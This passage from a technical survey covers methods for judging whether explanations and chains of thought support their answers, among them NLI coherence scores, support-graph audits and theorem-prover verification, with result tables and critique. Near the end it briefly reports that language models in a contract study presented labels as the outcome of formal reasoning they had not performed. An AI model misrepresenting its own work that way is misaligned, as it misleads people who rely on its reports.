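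If only half of the claims are true, it is odd that raters found strong coherence in 76.8% of the explanations. They were probably judging something looser than the formal definition. One sample question asked which of the four verdicts the rater would give the claim after reading the entire explanation. The raters also disagreed often, with overall agreement on the journalists' explanations between 54% and 66%, depending on the type of question. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.24 and 0.48.

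Kotonya and Toni concluded that NLI was a reliable approximation for weak global and local coherence, though they wanted a larger human study to confirm it. The human and model percentages are closer for those two properties, but people rated only a small sample of what the models checked, and similar percentages don't show that people and models would agree about any particular explanation. The results for machine-written explanations are less encouraging. People found weak coherence in 98.4% of the journalists' explanations, 88.8% of those from one summarisation model and 76.8% of those from another. The decomposable attention model's figures were 87.6%, 89.5% and 89.7%, which show no such decline.

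Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me Why*, repeated the evaluation with explanations from large language models. The original code for the three measures was not public, so they wrote their own and added a stronger NLI model. With that model, 22.0% of the journalists' explanations had strong coherence, several times the earlier figures. Five annotators also rated 52 explanations from each of the selected systems. The table covers the systems that were given the correct verdict and had to explain it. The last column gives the share of explanations that led the annotator to the right verdict, left out nothing important and added nothing from outside the claim and the article.

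| Source of the explanations | Strong global | Weak global | Met the three human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 1.4% | 92.7% | 76.9% |
| Llama-70B, no examples | 4.0% | 83.8% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 15.3% | 90.6% | 42.3% |
| Llama-70B, with examples | 30.4% | 94.3% | 32.7% |
| Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned | 30.5% | 94.0% | 36.5% |
| Journalists | 22.0% | 93.0% | 25.0% |

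The annotators gave the lowest ratings to the systems that scored highest on strong coherence. Some of these systems' explanations did little more than repeat the claim. For example, one false claim was that the Obama administration had shut down Amber Alert, the US warning system for missing children, during a government shutdown. The fine-tuned Vicuna's explanation of why this was false repeated that the administration had shut it down. Every sentence of that explanation entails the claim, so it has perfect strong coherence.

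A stricter human score also required explanations to be consistent and free of repetition. The reversal disappeared on that score, but strong coherence still didn't predict which systems people preferred. The journalists' explanations did badly on both human scores, partly because half of them used information that wasn't in the article.

### Looking for contradictions

If requiring every sentence to entail the answer is too strict, one alternative is to check only that nothing in the explanation conflicts. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed a set of 18 scores for chains of thought. Most of them measure similarity or fluency, but two use an NLI model's probability of contradiction, written *p* below. For a chain with steps h₁ to h_N and a question with sentences s₁ to s_T, they are

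Self-Consistency = 1 − max p(hᵢ, hⱼ), over all pairs of steps

Source-Consistency = 1 − max p(hᵢ, sⱼ), over all pairs of a step and a question sentence

Suppose a chain has three steps: dolphins come to the surface to breathe, dolphins feed their young milk, and dolphins never leave deep water. The NLI model might give the first and third steps a contradiction probability of 0.71, and the other two pairs 0.02 and 0.05. Self-Consistency is one minus the highest of these, or 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. Using the average instead would give 0.74 and hide the contradiction. Golovneva and colleagues use the maximum because they regard a contradiction anywhere in the chain as a failure of the whole argument.

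As with whole explanations, a lack of contradiction is a weaker condition than support, so a chain of irrelevant remarks should score close to 1. Checking sentences in pairs can also miss a contradiction among three sentences. For example, "A dolphin is either a fish or a mammal," "A dolphin is not a fish" and "A dolphin is not a mammal" cannot all be true, but any two of them can be true together.

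Golovneva and colleagues measured how well their scores detect errors with a statistic called Somers' D. Among all pairs of chains in which only one has a given error, D is the share in which the chain without the error scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. It is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a useless one. On five datasets of model-written chains with errors marked by people, the best D from the two contradiction scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.58. Each of these figures is the highest result over several types of error, so they overstate how well the scores typically perform.

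Individual cases show how the scores go wrong. In one, the question was whether a description of people waiting in a line for beer and curry supports the claim that people are standing in line. The chain's answer was no, because they were not *just* standing in line. This contradicts the description, yet Source-Consistency was 0.976. In another dataset, of school mathematics problems, Self-Consistency had a high D of 0.98 for detecting repeated steps, but only two chains had that error. Repetition also isn't a contradiction, so the NLI model's scores presumably reflected something else in those chains.

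Scores also don't mean the same thing on different datasets. Golovneva and colleagues found that a threshold that separated sound chains from flawed ones on one dataset could reject nearly every chain on another, including the sound ones. They illustrated this with a similarity score but found the same trend across their measures generally. Anyone using a threshold would have to reset it for each new kind of question.

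### Testing the conclusion of each step

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, brought entailment back, but with a better choice of what to compare. They treat a chain as an informal proof, in which each step uses some premises to reach a conclusion. One of their examples comes from a question about what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth. A model started from two facts, that the Moon is a moon and that Earth is a planet, and concluded that both of them are planets. A program splits this step into two premises and a conclusion, and an NLI model then makes two checks:

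- *Within the step*, it joins the premises together and scores whether they entail the conclusion. Here they don't, because the Moon is not said to be a planet.
- *Between steps*, it compares the conclusion with the question's background information and with every earlier conclusion, and takes 1 minus the highest probability of contradiction.

Joining the premises solves the problem that dolphin explanation (a) posed for strong global coherence. If a step reads "Animals that feed their young milk are mammals, and dolphins feed their young milk, so a dolphin is a mammal," the rule and the fact form a joint premise. However, the check between steps still detects only contradictions.

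Prasad and colleagues tested both checks on science explanations in which they had planted errors. The figures are Somers' D.

| Check | Invented statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment within the step | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| No contradiction between steps | 0.14 | 0.90 |

Both checks caught negated statements, but only the entailment check was much use against invented ones. An invented statement usually doesn't contradict anything, so a search for contradictions misses it.

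The entailment check depends on splitting the steps correctly. When Prasad and colleagues replaced the program's splits with ones from the dataset's annotations, D for invented statements rose from 0.71 to 0.89. Treating the whole chain as one step made detection worse for every type of error, because the check then covered only the final conclusion. Limiting the contradiction check to the previous step or two lowered D for negated statements from 0.90 to between 0.79 and 0.84.

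Planted errors are easier to find than the ones models make on their own. On the school mathematics problems, the method's best correctness measure had a D of only 0.25 for logical errors, and that measure may have been a more lenient, information-based one. If there are no ties, a D of 0.25 means the sound chain scores higher in about 62 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 for guessing. ROSCOE's contradiction scores reached 0.22 on the same data, so adding entailment helped only slightly.

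Another limitation is that the method tests a conclusion against the premises in the same step without checking where those premises came from. For example, "Every sea animal with fins is a fish, and dolphins are sea animals with fins, so a dolphin is a fish" passes the first check, and it passes the second if nothing in the question or earlier in the chain contradicts it.

### Combining the scores

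Prasad and colleagues score a chain by its lowest-scoring step because they consider a chain only as good as its worst step. Other rules can give very different results, as these invented entailment scores show.

| Scores of the steps | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

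The average is a poor choice for a proof because three good steps can't make up for a broken one. Using the lowest score identifies the broken step in the first row but treats four doubtful steps as no worse than one. The product accounts for the number of steps, and it would be the right rule if each score were the true probability that a step is sound and the steps failed independently. NLI scores don't meet these conditions, and multiplying many scores slightly below 1 gives a low result, so the product can reject a long chain in which every step is sound.

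Taking the highest contradiction probability also penalises long chains. A ten-step chain has 45 pairs of steps. If an NLI model wrongly labels 2% of consistent pairs as contradictions, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one pair in about 60% of ten-step chains that contain no contradiction.

All of these rules share the assumption that the answer depends on every step. If a chain contains a sound argument and an irrelevant remark about ships, the remark gets a low entailment score and lowers the whole chain's score. Avoiding this requires knowing which steps the answer depends on.

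### Tracing support back to the question

Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, built a six-step method that judges each segment of a model's reasoning separately, by whether a path of support leads from it back to the question. The method represents the reasoning as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can start from several points at once, so that two premises can jointly support a conclusion.

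1. **Split.** Divide the reasoning into segments at punctuation marks. S₁ is the question with any background information, and S₂, S₃ and so on are the model's segments.
2. **List premise sets.** For each segment, take every earlier segment, and every pair of earlier segments, as a possible set of premises.
3. **Label.** Show a language model one premise set and one segment, and ask for one of four labels. Three are the standard NLI labels. The fourth, "implied", is for premises that make the segment plausible without establishing it.
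4. **Prune.** Discard the neutral links. Discard an implied link if its nearest premise is three or more segments back, because weak support at a distance often reflects only a shared topic. If one premise is already enough, discard pairs that merely add to it. Keep contradictions as evidence against the segment.
5. **Search backward.** Start from the segment being tested and pick one of its remaining premise sets. Any one set will do (the OR part), but every segment in it must then pass the same test (the AND part). A branch succeeds when it reaches S₁.
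6. **Give a verdict.** The segment is *supported* if some premise set succeeds completely. It is *unsupported* if it has premise sets but all of them fail, and an *orphan* if it has none. A segment that earlier text contradicts also fails.

The number of premise sets grows quickly. Eight segments and a question require up to 120 labels, and 20 segments require up to 1,540.

Here is a small example, with the labels a careful reader might give.

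| Segment | Text | Premise set used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | "Animals that feed their young milk are mammals. Dolphins nurse their calves. Is a dolphin a fish or a mammal?" | (starting point) | |
| S₂ | "Dolphins feed their young milk." | S₁, entailment | supported |
| S₃ | "Dolphins often swim alongside ships." | none | orphan |
| S₄ | "So a dolphin is a mammal." | S₁ and S₂ together, entailment | supported |
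| S₅ | "Sailors must find dolphins easy to spot." | S₃, implied | unsupported |

To test S₄, the search picks the set containing S₁ and S₂. S₁ is the starting point, and S₂ traces directly back to it, so both pass and S₄ is supported. S₃, the remark about ships, doesn't affect this result because S₄ doesn't depend on it. S₅ fails because its only premise is S₃, which has no support of its own.

Kohli and colleagues state that their method does not check facts. Its verdicts concern only the structure of an explanation. S₃ is true, but it fails because nothing before it gives a reason to believe it. The rule about milk would also fail, as an orphan, if the model supplied it from general knowledge instead of finding it in S₁, and a conclusion that relied on it could then fail too. Conversely, a false statement in the background information can fully support everything that follows from it.

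### How well the search finds bad reasoning

Kohli and colleagues tested the method on 916 segments from solutions to olympiad mathematics problems and on UroReason, a new dataset made from 40 real cases in children's urology. A small language model recommended the next clinical step in each case and gave its reasons, which came to 305 segments. Two physicians marked 160 of these as correct and 145 as wrong or uncertain.

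The researchers used four open models in two ways. As direct judges, the models read the case and decided whether each segment was correct. In the audit, the same models only supplied the four labels, and the search did the rest. The main measure was balanced F1, which combines the share of correct segments accepted (*A*) with the share of bad segments rejected (*R*):

balanced F1 = 2AR / (A + R)

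The last column below gives the share of all 305 clinical segments that each method judged correctly. It is calculated from the published rates and doesn't appear in the study.

| Model and method | Correct segments accepted | Bad segments rejected | Balanced F1 | All segments judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct | 95% | 21% | 0.34 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, audit | 53% | 64% | 0.58 | 58% |
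| GPT-OSS-20B, direct | 98% | 10% | 0.19 | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, audit | 56% | 59% | 0.57 | 57% |
| Gemma 4, direct | 99% | 23% | 0.37 | 63% |
| Gemma 4, audit | 52% | 61% | 0.56 | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 96% | 4% | 0.08 | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B, audit | 59% | 51% | 0.55 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, direct | 82% | 43% | 0.57 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90% | 41% | 0.56 | 67% |

The open models were very lenient as direct judges. Qwen3-30B detected only 6 of the 145 bad segments. The audit raised balanced F1 from 0.08–0.37 to 0.55–0.58, which Kohli and colleagues present as a clear gain in reliability.

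The gain is smaller than it looks because balanced F1 heavily penalizes a judge that nearly always gives the same answer. The audit scores only a little higher than tossing a coin for each segment, which would score about 0.50. It rejects 41% to 48% of the correct segments, and with two of the four models it judges fewer segments correctly overall than the direct method does. The audit mainly makes models that accept too many segments reject more of them. It does not make them much better at telling correct segments from incorrect ones, and the two commercial models did this better without the audit.

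Rejecting too many segments may still be the right choice if a missed error is dangerous and a physician will review whatever the audit rejects. But the physician would also have to review nearly half of the correct segments.

In mathematics, the audit helped the weaker judges and hurt the stronger ones. Balanced F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.68 for Gemma 4 and from 0.47 to 0.60 for Qwen3-30B, but fell from 0.68 to 0.63 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.67 to 0.65 for GPT-OSS-20B. DeepSeek V4-Flash achieved the best result, 0.72, as a direct judge.

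The kinds of failure also differed between the two fields. In mathematics, 26% to 32% of segments were orphans and 23% to 33% were unsupported. In the clinical cases, 38% to 46% were orphans and only 6% to 10% were unsupported. Kohli and colleagues take this to mean that mathematical reasoning tends to fail partway along a chain, while clinical reasoning tends to introduce plausible claims that don't follow from anything earlier. That may be right, but the method could produce some of the difference. Links in the clinical cases were more often implied, and pruning removes implied links when the premise is too far back.

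In one clinical case, the audit reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. A boy had recovered from testicular pain, and a scan had found a mild varicocele, a swelling of the veins. The model recommended reassurance and monitoring, which the physicians marked as problematic. The recommendation rested on two earlier segments, one about the varicocele and one saying that an emergency was unlikely because the boy had no fever or other warning signs. The audit treated the second segment as an orphan, so it rejected the recommendation too. But the physicians had marked that segment as correct, and it drew on the facts of the case. If the labelling model had detected that connection, the audit would probably have approved the bad recommendation.

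### Learning from the graph

Kohli and colleagues use a fixed rule to decide which patterns of support are good enough. Jaulmes and Alam (2026), in *LCoT-GV*, let a neural network learn this from examples. They work with the chains that reasoning models produce, which can run to thousands of steps. Their program starts a new step at words such as "So", "Actually" and "Wait". It then uses a small NLI model to compare each step with text from earlier in the chain, and adds a link when the score for entailment or contradiction is above 0.7. Each step gets at most three entailment links and two contradiction links. Because the NLI model runs locally, building the graph requires no calls to a large language model.

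A graph attention network, a neural network that passes information along a graph's links, then learns to predict whether the chain's final answer is correct. Jaulmes and Alam used 8,000 chains, half of which had correct answers. They compared the network with LCoT2Tree, an earlier method that uses a large language model to arrange the steps into a tree, and with a classifier that uses only the chain's length. The table shows each method's published accuracy, averaged over the two reasoning models for which all three methods have results.

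| Questions | LCoT-GV | LCoT2Tree | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 78.3% | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 88.8% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.9% | 72.5% | 59.0% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 70.3% | 79.2% | 75.0% |

LCoT-GV did better than LCoT2Tree on science and programming and worse on the other two. In mathematics, it even did worse than using chain length alone, which Jaulmes and Alam attribute to language models' difficulty with mathematical inference. They report an average of 76.6% for LCoT-GV and 74.7% for LCoT2Tree, but the simple average of LCoT2Tree's published scores is 75.6%, so the lead is about one point.

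It isn't clear how much the NLI links contribute, because the network also receives a numerical summary of each step's text. When Jaulmes and Alam replaced those summaries with facts about the graph's shape, such as how many links each step had, average accuracy fell to 53–55%, close to guessing. Removing the contradiction links lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 points. They did not test a version that kept the text summaries and removed the entailment links, which would have shown whether the entailment links helped.

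The network is also trained to predict whether a chain ends in a correct answer, rather than whether its steps support that answer. Training therefore counts a lucky guess after bad reasoning as a success and a careful argument from one false premise as a failure.

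## Good explanations that fail because premises are missing

Dolphin explanation (b), "Dolphins feed their young milk," fails a strict entailment test because it leaves out the rule that animals that feed their young milk are mammals. Speakers leave out such rules because their listeners already know them and stating them every time would make conversation tedious.

Other explanations have a gap that no true premise can fill. "Dolphins come to the surface to breathe" makes it likely that a dolphin is a mammal, since few fish do this. It would entail the answer if every sea animal that came up for air were a mammal, but sea turtles come up for air too. A test that accepts only entailment therefore gives this evidence the same label as the remark about ships.

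### Translating human explanations into logic

*Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas, 2021) translated human explanations into formal logic to find out how common such gaps are. The explanations came from three datasets, and other researchers treat them as models of what a system should produce. WorldTree explains the answers to elementary science questions in about six sentences each. QASC also covers science, but each explanation is two facts picked from a fixed collection. Explanations in e-SNLI are usually one sentence long. Online workers produced the explanations in QASC and e-SNLI but not those in WorldTree.

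The method, called Explanation Entailment Verification, has three steps:

1. **Define the problem.** Combine the question and its correct answer into a conclusion, and list the explanation's sentences as premises. For e-SNLI, the premises also include the original caption.
2. **Formalise.** Translate the premises and conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties.
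3. **Verify.** Decide whether the premises entail the conclusion, and put the explanation in one of five categories.

In first-order logic, dolphin explanation (b) becomes FeedsMilk(dolphin) and the answer becomes Mammal(dolphin). Logic treats these as two unrelated labels, so the first can be true while the second is false. The missing rule is

∀x (FeedsMilk(x) → Mammal(x))

which means "for every x, if x feeds its young milk, then x is a mammal." Once someone adds the rule, the answer follows.

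The table gives the share of explanations in each category.

| Category | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| Valid, some premises unnecessary | 26.5% | 7.8% | 31.4% | 21.9% |
| Invalid, plausible premise missing | 38.8% | 21.6% | 17.6% | 26.0% |
| Invalid, logical error | 6.1% | 17.6% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Invalid, no discernible argument | 16.3% | 35.3% | 9.8% | 20.5% |
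| All invalid | 61.2% | 74.5% | 37.3% | 57.7% |

Most of the explanations were not valid arguments, although they had looked coherent enough to go into the datasets. The samples were small, however. Valentino and colleagues say they drew 100 examples from each dataset, but their percentages correspond to about 50 (12.24%, for instance, is 6 out of 49). That would make 87 of the 151 explanations invalid, and the percentage for any one dataset could easily be off by more than ten points.

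One WorldTree question shows how demanding the standard is. It asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is an inherited characteristic, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. The explanation even specifies that a plant is an organism and that "trait" means "characteristic".

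The argument still has two gaps. First, even if the environment affects acquired characteristics, it might also affect inherited ones, so the argument needs the reverse claim that everything the environment affects is acquired. English speakers often mean this when they use such a sentence, and Valentino and colleagues accepted that reading. Second, the question is about *changes* in the environment, while the explanation is about the environment itself, so the argument also needs a rule that if a change in something affects a trait, the thing itself affects the trait. Few people would think to write that rule down. With both additions the argument is valid, so the researchers put it in the category for missing plausible premises.

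By the same arithmetic, about 39 of the 87 invalid explanations were in that category. They fail in the same way as explanation (b), and a fair test of support should probably accept most of them. The other 48 had worse problems. One QASC explanation for why chordates belong to the vertebrates is that both have a closed circulatory system. But two groups can share a feature without one belonging to the other. (In this case, vertebrates are in fact a kind of chordate.)

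The category "no discernible argument" is harder to interpret. In one of its examples, the question is "What do plants require for reproduction?" and the answer is "animals". The explanation is that plants require seed dispersal and that animals probably disperse the seeds. This is some evidence for the answer, but the premise needed to make the argument valid would be false, because wind and water also disperse seeds. Formal logic has no category for such partial evidence, so this explanation is grouped with ones that have nothing to do with their answers.

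That question also has more than one plausible answer, because plants need energy and nutrients too, and both were among the options. Valentino and colleagues found that 49% of the QASC explanations and 27% of the WorldTree ones belonged to questions with several plausible answers and didn't show why the official one was better. An explanation can have this fault even if it entails its answer.

### Premises that were available but not cited

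*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) studies derivations whose missing premises are easier to locate. It uses P-FOLIO, a dataset of logic problems, each with a list of premises that should settle the answer. People wrote step-by-step derivations and cited the premises or earlier steps that each step relied on.

OpenAI's o3-mini translated the steps into logic, and a solver called Z3 checked them. A solver determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To test whether premises *S* entail a conclusion *c*, it examines

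S ∪ {¬c}

which is the set of premises with the opposite of the conclusion added. If these can't all be true, the premises entail the conclusion. For dolphin explanation (a), the set would contain the rule about milk, the fact that dolphins feed their young milk, and the claim that dolphins are not mammals. These are incompatible, so the explanation entails its answer.

Ansari and Liza first checked whether each step followed from the premises its author had cited. If it didn't, they checked it again using all the premises in the problem.

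| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Followed from the cited premises | 1,075 |
| Followed only from the full list of premises | 191 |
| Did not follow from the full list | 39 |
| Total checked by the solver | 1,305 |

The first check rejected 230 steps, or 18%, and the second cleared 83% of those. In one derivation, the author concluded that some German politician had belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The cited premise states that Heinrich Schmidt belonged to both. A different premise, which the author had evidently read but did not cite, identifies him as a German politician.

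Ansari and Liza examined the last 39 steps by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation by o3-mini and 7 to mistakes in the dataset's logical formulas. One of the human errors started from the premise that the Harry Styles song "As It Was" is not 12th-century classical music that Max listens to. The author concluded that the song is not from the 12th century, which is true but doesn't follow, because the premise only rules out the song having all three properties at once.

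Of the 386 complete derivations, 202 (52%) passed every check. Ansari and Liza had already excluded 354 problems whose logical formulas did not yield the official answer, so these derivations came from the cleaner problems.

The second check was possible because each problem came with a complete list of premises. An ordinary explanation has no such list, and the missing premise is something the reader is supposed to know, so someone has to judge whether a suitable reader would know it.

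### Ways to represent weaker support

Adding premises can't fix the explanation "Dolphins come to the surface to breathe," because the rule linking it to the answer is false. Several variants of NLI allow for evidence that supports a conclusion without entailing it.

*Abductive NLI* involves choosing which of several hypotheses best accounts for what someone has observed. A typical problem gives two observations and two events, and the task is to pick the event that more plausibly happened in between. Suppose a plate of fish was on the table at noon, and at one o'clock the plate was empty and the cat was asleep beside it. "The cat ate the fish" is a better hypothesis than "A burglar took the fish," although the observations entail neither. The same test could be applied to explanations by judging how well each answer accounts for the facts in the explanation. For example, "mammal" accounts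 for coming up for air better than "fish" does. The result depends on which answers are compared, so one answer can be better than another even if neither is well supported.

*Defeasible inference* concerns conclusions that new information can overturn. The model receives a premise, a hypothesis that the premise makes likely, and an additional fact, and it decides whether the fact strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. If an animal beside a boat has come up for air, it may well be a mammal. Learning that it has a blowhole strengthens that conclusion, and learning that it has a shell weakens it. An explanation can play the part of the additional fact. It then strengthens the answer if

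P(answer | question, explanation) > P(answer | question)

where P(… | …) is the probability of the first thing given the second. This is close to the everyday idea of giving a reason, and (b) would pass while the remark about ships would barely change the probability. But a fact that raises the probability from 1% to 2% also strengthens the answer, so a useful test would need to measure the size of the effect as well as its direction. A judge that already knows that dolphins are mammals also starts with a probability near 1, which leaves no room for any explanation to raise it. Philosophers of science know this as the problem of old evidence. The judge would have to estimate what someone would believe who knew about milk and mammals but not about dolphins.

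*Entailed Between the Lines* instead gives implied entailments, such as the step from milk to mammals, their own label, which also covers what speakers mean without saying. When Sophie answers a party invitation with "I am too tired," she implies that she would rather not go. The researchers collected 10,000 premises with four hypotheses each, mostly written by Google's Gemini, and used them to test models trained on four existing NLI datasets. All four models recognised more than 90% of the explicit entailments, but three recognised only 50% to 53% of the implied ones. The fourth, trained on examples chosen because earlier models had got them wrong, recognised 71%.

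An ordinary NLI classifier could therefore easily reject (b), and the extra label would help identify explanations that depend on what the reader knows. But the label doesn't measure how strong the support is, because it also covers some inferences that are only likely. In one example, Teresa asks Alicia whether she wants to hang out later, and Alicia replies that she could do with a stiff drink. Her reply is officially labelled as implying that she hopes to spend time with Teresa. She may well hope so, but she could also be planning to drink alone.

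### People disagree about what follows

If the label depends on what readers know, different readers will sometimes choose different labels, as the SNLI annotators did. Even specialists trained in logic, who sorted human explanations into Valentino and colleagues' five categories, chose the same category only 70% to 75% of the time.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, found the same kind of disagreement in contracts. They used the rules of formal logic to relabel pairs from ContractNLI, a dataset based on real non-disclosure agreements. This changed 71 labels from entailment to neutral and only 14 from neutral to entailment. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the pairs (kappa 0.63). They disagreed mainly between entailment and neutral, over whether a clause contained enough information, and rarely over whether two statements were incompatible.

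Some of the relabelling seems right. One clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The hypothesis that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement doesn't follow, because the agreement might not state the purpose. Another decision is more debatable. A clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed," and the hypothesis is that confidential information may include things conveyed verbally. The new label is neutral because the clause never specifies that speech is a way of disclosing information, but a lawyer seems very unlikely to accept that objection.

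A benchmark with one correct label per pair does not record this kind of disagreement. If 70 of 100 readers would accept (b), an entailment score of 0.7 may reflect their judgments well, but the benchmark would count it as too low or too high, depending on which label the annotators chose.

### Using a theorem prover to find and fill the gap

A classifier's low score doesn't show which premise is missing. A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs and checks them, can provide more information because an attempted proof fails at a particular step. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, used this to repair explanations. Their system, Explanation-Refiner, combines a large language model with Isabelle/HOL, a widely used proof assistant. It works in a loop:

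1. **Translate.** The language model turns each sentence of the explanation into an axiom, a statement the prover takes as given. It turns the original premise and hypothesis into a theorem to prove. If Isabelle reports a syntax error, the model tries to correct it, up to three times.
2. **Attempt the proof.** The model outlines an argument in English and then writes it as formal steps, which Isabelle checks.
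3. **Find the gap.** If the proof fails, the system identifies the first step that failed and the sentences it relied on.
4. **Repair.** The system removes sentences that the proof doesn't use. The language model then rewrites the explanation in light of the error.
5. **Repeat.** The new explanation goes through the same process, for up to ten rounds.

In one e-SNLI example, a woman in black-framed glasses looks through a photo album, and the hypothesis is that there is a lady with a book. The human explanation was that the lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book, but the proof failed. It failed again with the second version, which was that a woman can be called a lady and a photo album is a type of book. The proof succeeded with the third version, which added that a woman who is looking through a photo album is with a book.

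*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents an improved version of the system, Faithful-Refiner, which analyses the grammar of each sentence before translating it, checks the axioms for contradictions and gives the model more precise information about failed steps. The table shows the share of explanations that the prover accepted before and after repair, using the best language model in each study. The first column repeats the share that human specialists judged valid in 2021.

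| Dataset | Valid according to specialists | GPT-4 (2024), before repair | GPT-4 (2024), after repair | DeepSeek-V3 (2025), before repair | DeepSeek-V3 (2025), after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 63% | 36% | 84% | 41% | 95% |
| QASC | 25% | 12% | 55% | 17% | 90% |
| WorldTree | 39% | 2% | 37% | 7% | 73% |

Much of the improvement came from the new method rather than the new model, since DeepSeek-V3 reached only 69%, 38% and 31% with the older system. Detailed feedback was especially important for long explanations. When Quan and colleagues told GPT-4o only whether the proof had succeeded, its final result on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17%.

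The scores before repair are much lower than the specialists' figures. The samples may have contained different explanations, but Quan and colleagues used the same sampling method, and a drop from 39% to 2% is too large to be chance. The system must have rejected many explanations that a specialist would have called valid, because it translated them badly or failed to find a proof that existed. The prover can even give different verdicts on the same formulas in different runs, so *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) runs it several times and takes a majority vote.

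### Supplying premises without rewriting the explanation

One can make any explanation valid by adding the right premise. "Dolphins often swim alongside ships" entails that a dolphin is a mammal if one adds "Animals that swim alongside ships are mammals." For any explanation, one can add "If this explanation is true, then the answer is true." One therefore can't judge an argument by whether some premise would complete it. The added premise has to be one that a reader could reasonably accept, so the test is partly a test of truth.

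*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) builds this condition into a method for checking chains of thought. A language model translates each step into logic, and the solver Z3 checks whether the step follows from what the chain has already established. If it doesn't, the model looks for a supporting premise in the question, the source document or common sense. The new premise must be consistent with everything so far and must make the step follow. An LLM judge can then assess whether the premise is acceptable.

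In one example, a boy called Charlie was born in 2005, and the chain's next step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow until the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Feng and colleagues add that the method would have reported a contradiction if the step had been that Charlie is at most 15. That seems to be a mistake, because "at most 15" is compatible with "at most 18" but doesn't follow from it. The correct verdict is that the step lacks support.

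The table shows how much the added premises matter. The chains came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also did the translating.

| Dataset | Chains passing without added premises | Chains passing with added premises | Correct answers among passing chains | Correct answers among all chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial logic problems) | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
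| SARA (tax law) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Almost no chain passed as written, and most failed even with help. Since about 80% of the answers were correct, a failed check is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. A pass is more informative on the logic problems than on the biomedical ones, where the share of correct answers is only three points higher among chains that pass.

The LLM judge rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable, depending on the dataset, but only 77% to 81% as necessary. These figures are one language model's ratings of premises generated by another, so they are weaker evidence than the solver's check of the logic.

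### When the translation is wrong

A prover checks formulas, so its verdict applies to the English explanation only if the formulas mean the same thing. In one P-FOLIO problem, a premise states that Wildfeed exists as an unannounced program, and a person correctly concluded that Wildfeed is a program. The dataset's formula treats "Wildfeed" as a property that something can have, but o3-mini translated it as the name of an individual. The solver treated the two as unrelated, so it rejected a step that does little more than repeat the premise.

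An experiment in the 2024 study by Quan and colleagues best shows the effect of translation. When Llama 2, a weaker open model, did all the work, only 7% of the e-SNLI explanations were accepted. When GPT-4 did the translation and Llama 2 did the repairs, 65% were accepted. Most of the original failures were therefore due to the translation rather than to the explanations or Llama 2's ability to repair them.

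Contracts, with their long sentences and unstated assumptions, are harder still. Wang and colleagues had five language models translate contract clauses into logic for the Z3 solver. The solver's results matched the human labels in 42% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, whereas always choosing the most common label would have matched 48%. Some failures came from faulty solver code. Among the wrong labels, the most common error for every model was calling an entailment neutral. When asked for a label directly, every model most often made the reverse error, calling a neutral pair an entailment. An inference fails in the solver if the translation leaves out an assumption it needs, but a model asked only for a label fills in the assumption without stating it.

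Wang and colleagues also had the models work out the labels from the formulas. All five models matched the human labels more often than Z3 did with the same formulas. But they sometimes gave a label that differed from the solver's and presented it as the result of formal reasoning they had not carried out. Their higher accuracy therefore isn't evidence that they followed the logic.

Translation errors can also make a bad explanation pass. If the translator turns "Some animals are mammals" into "All animals are mammals," the prover can show that a dolphin is a mammal just from the fact that it is an animal. The prover accepts this because the proof itself is correct. Faithful-Refiner asks a language model to look for such overgeneralisations. When Quan and colleagues removed this check with DeepSeek-V3, people who inspected a sample of the formulas found this type of error 6 to 10 percentage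 points more often. Success rates stayed within three points of their earlier values on all three datasets, so they would not have shown that the check was useful.

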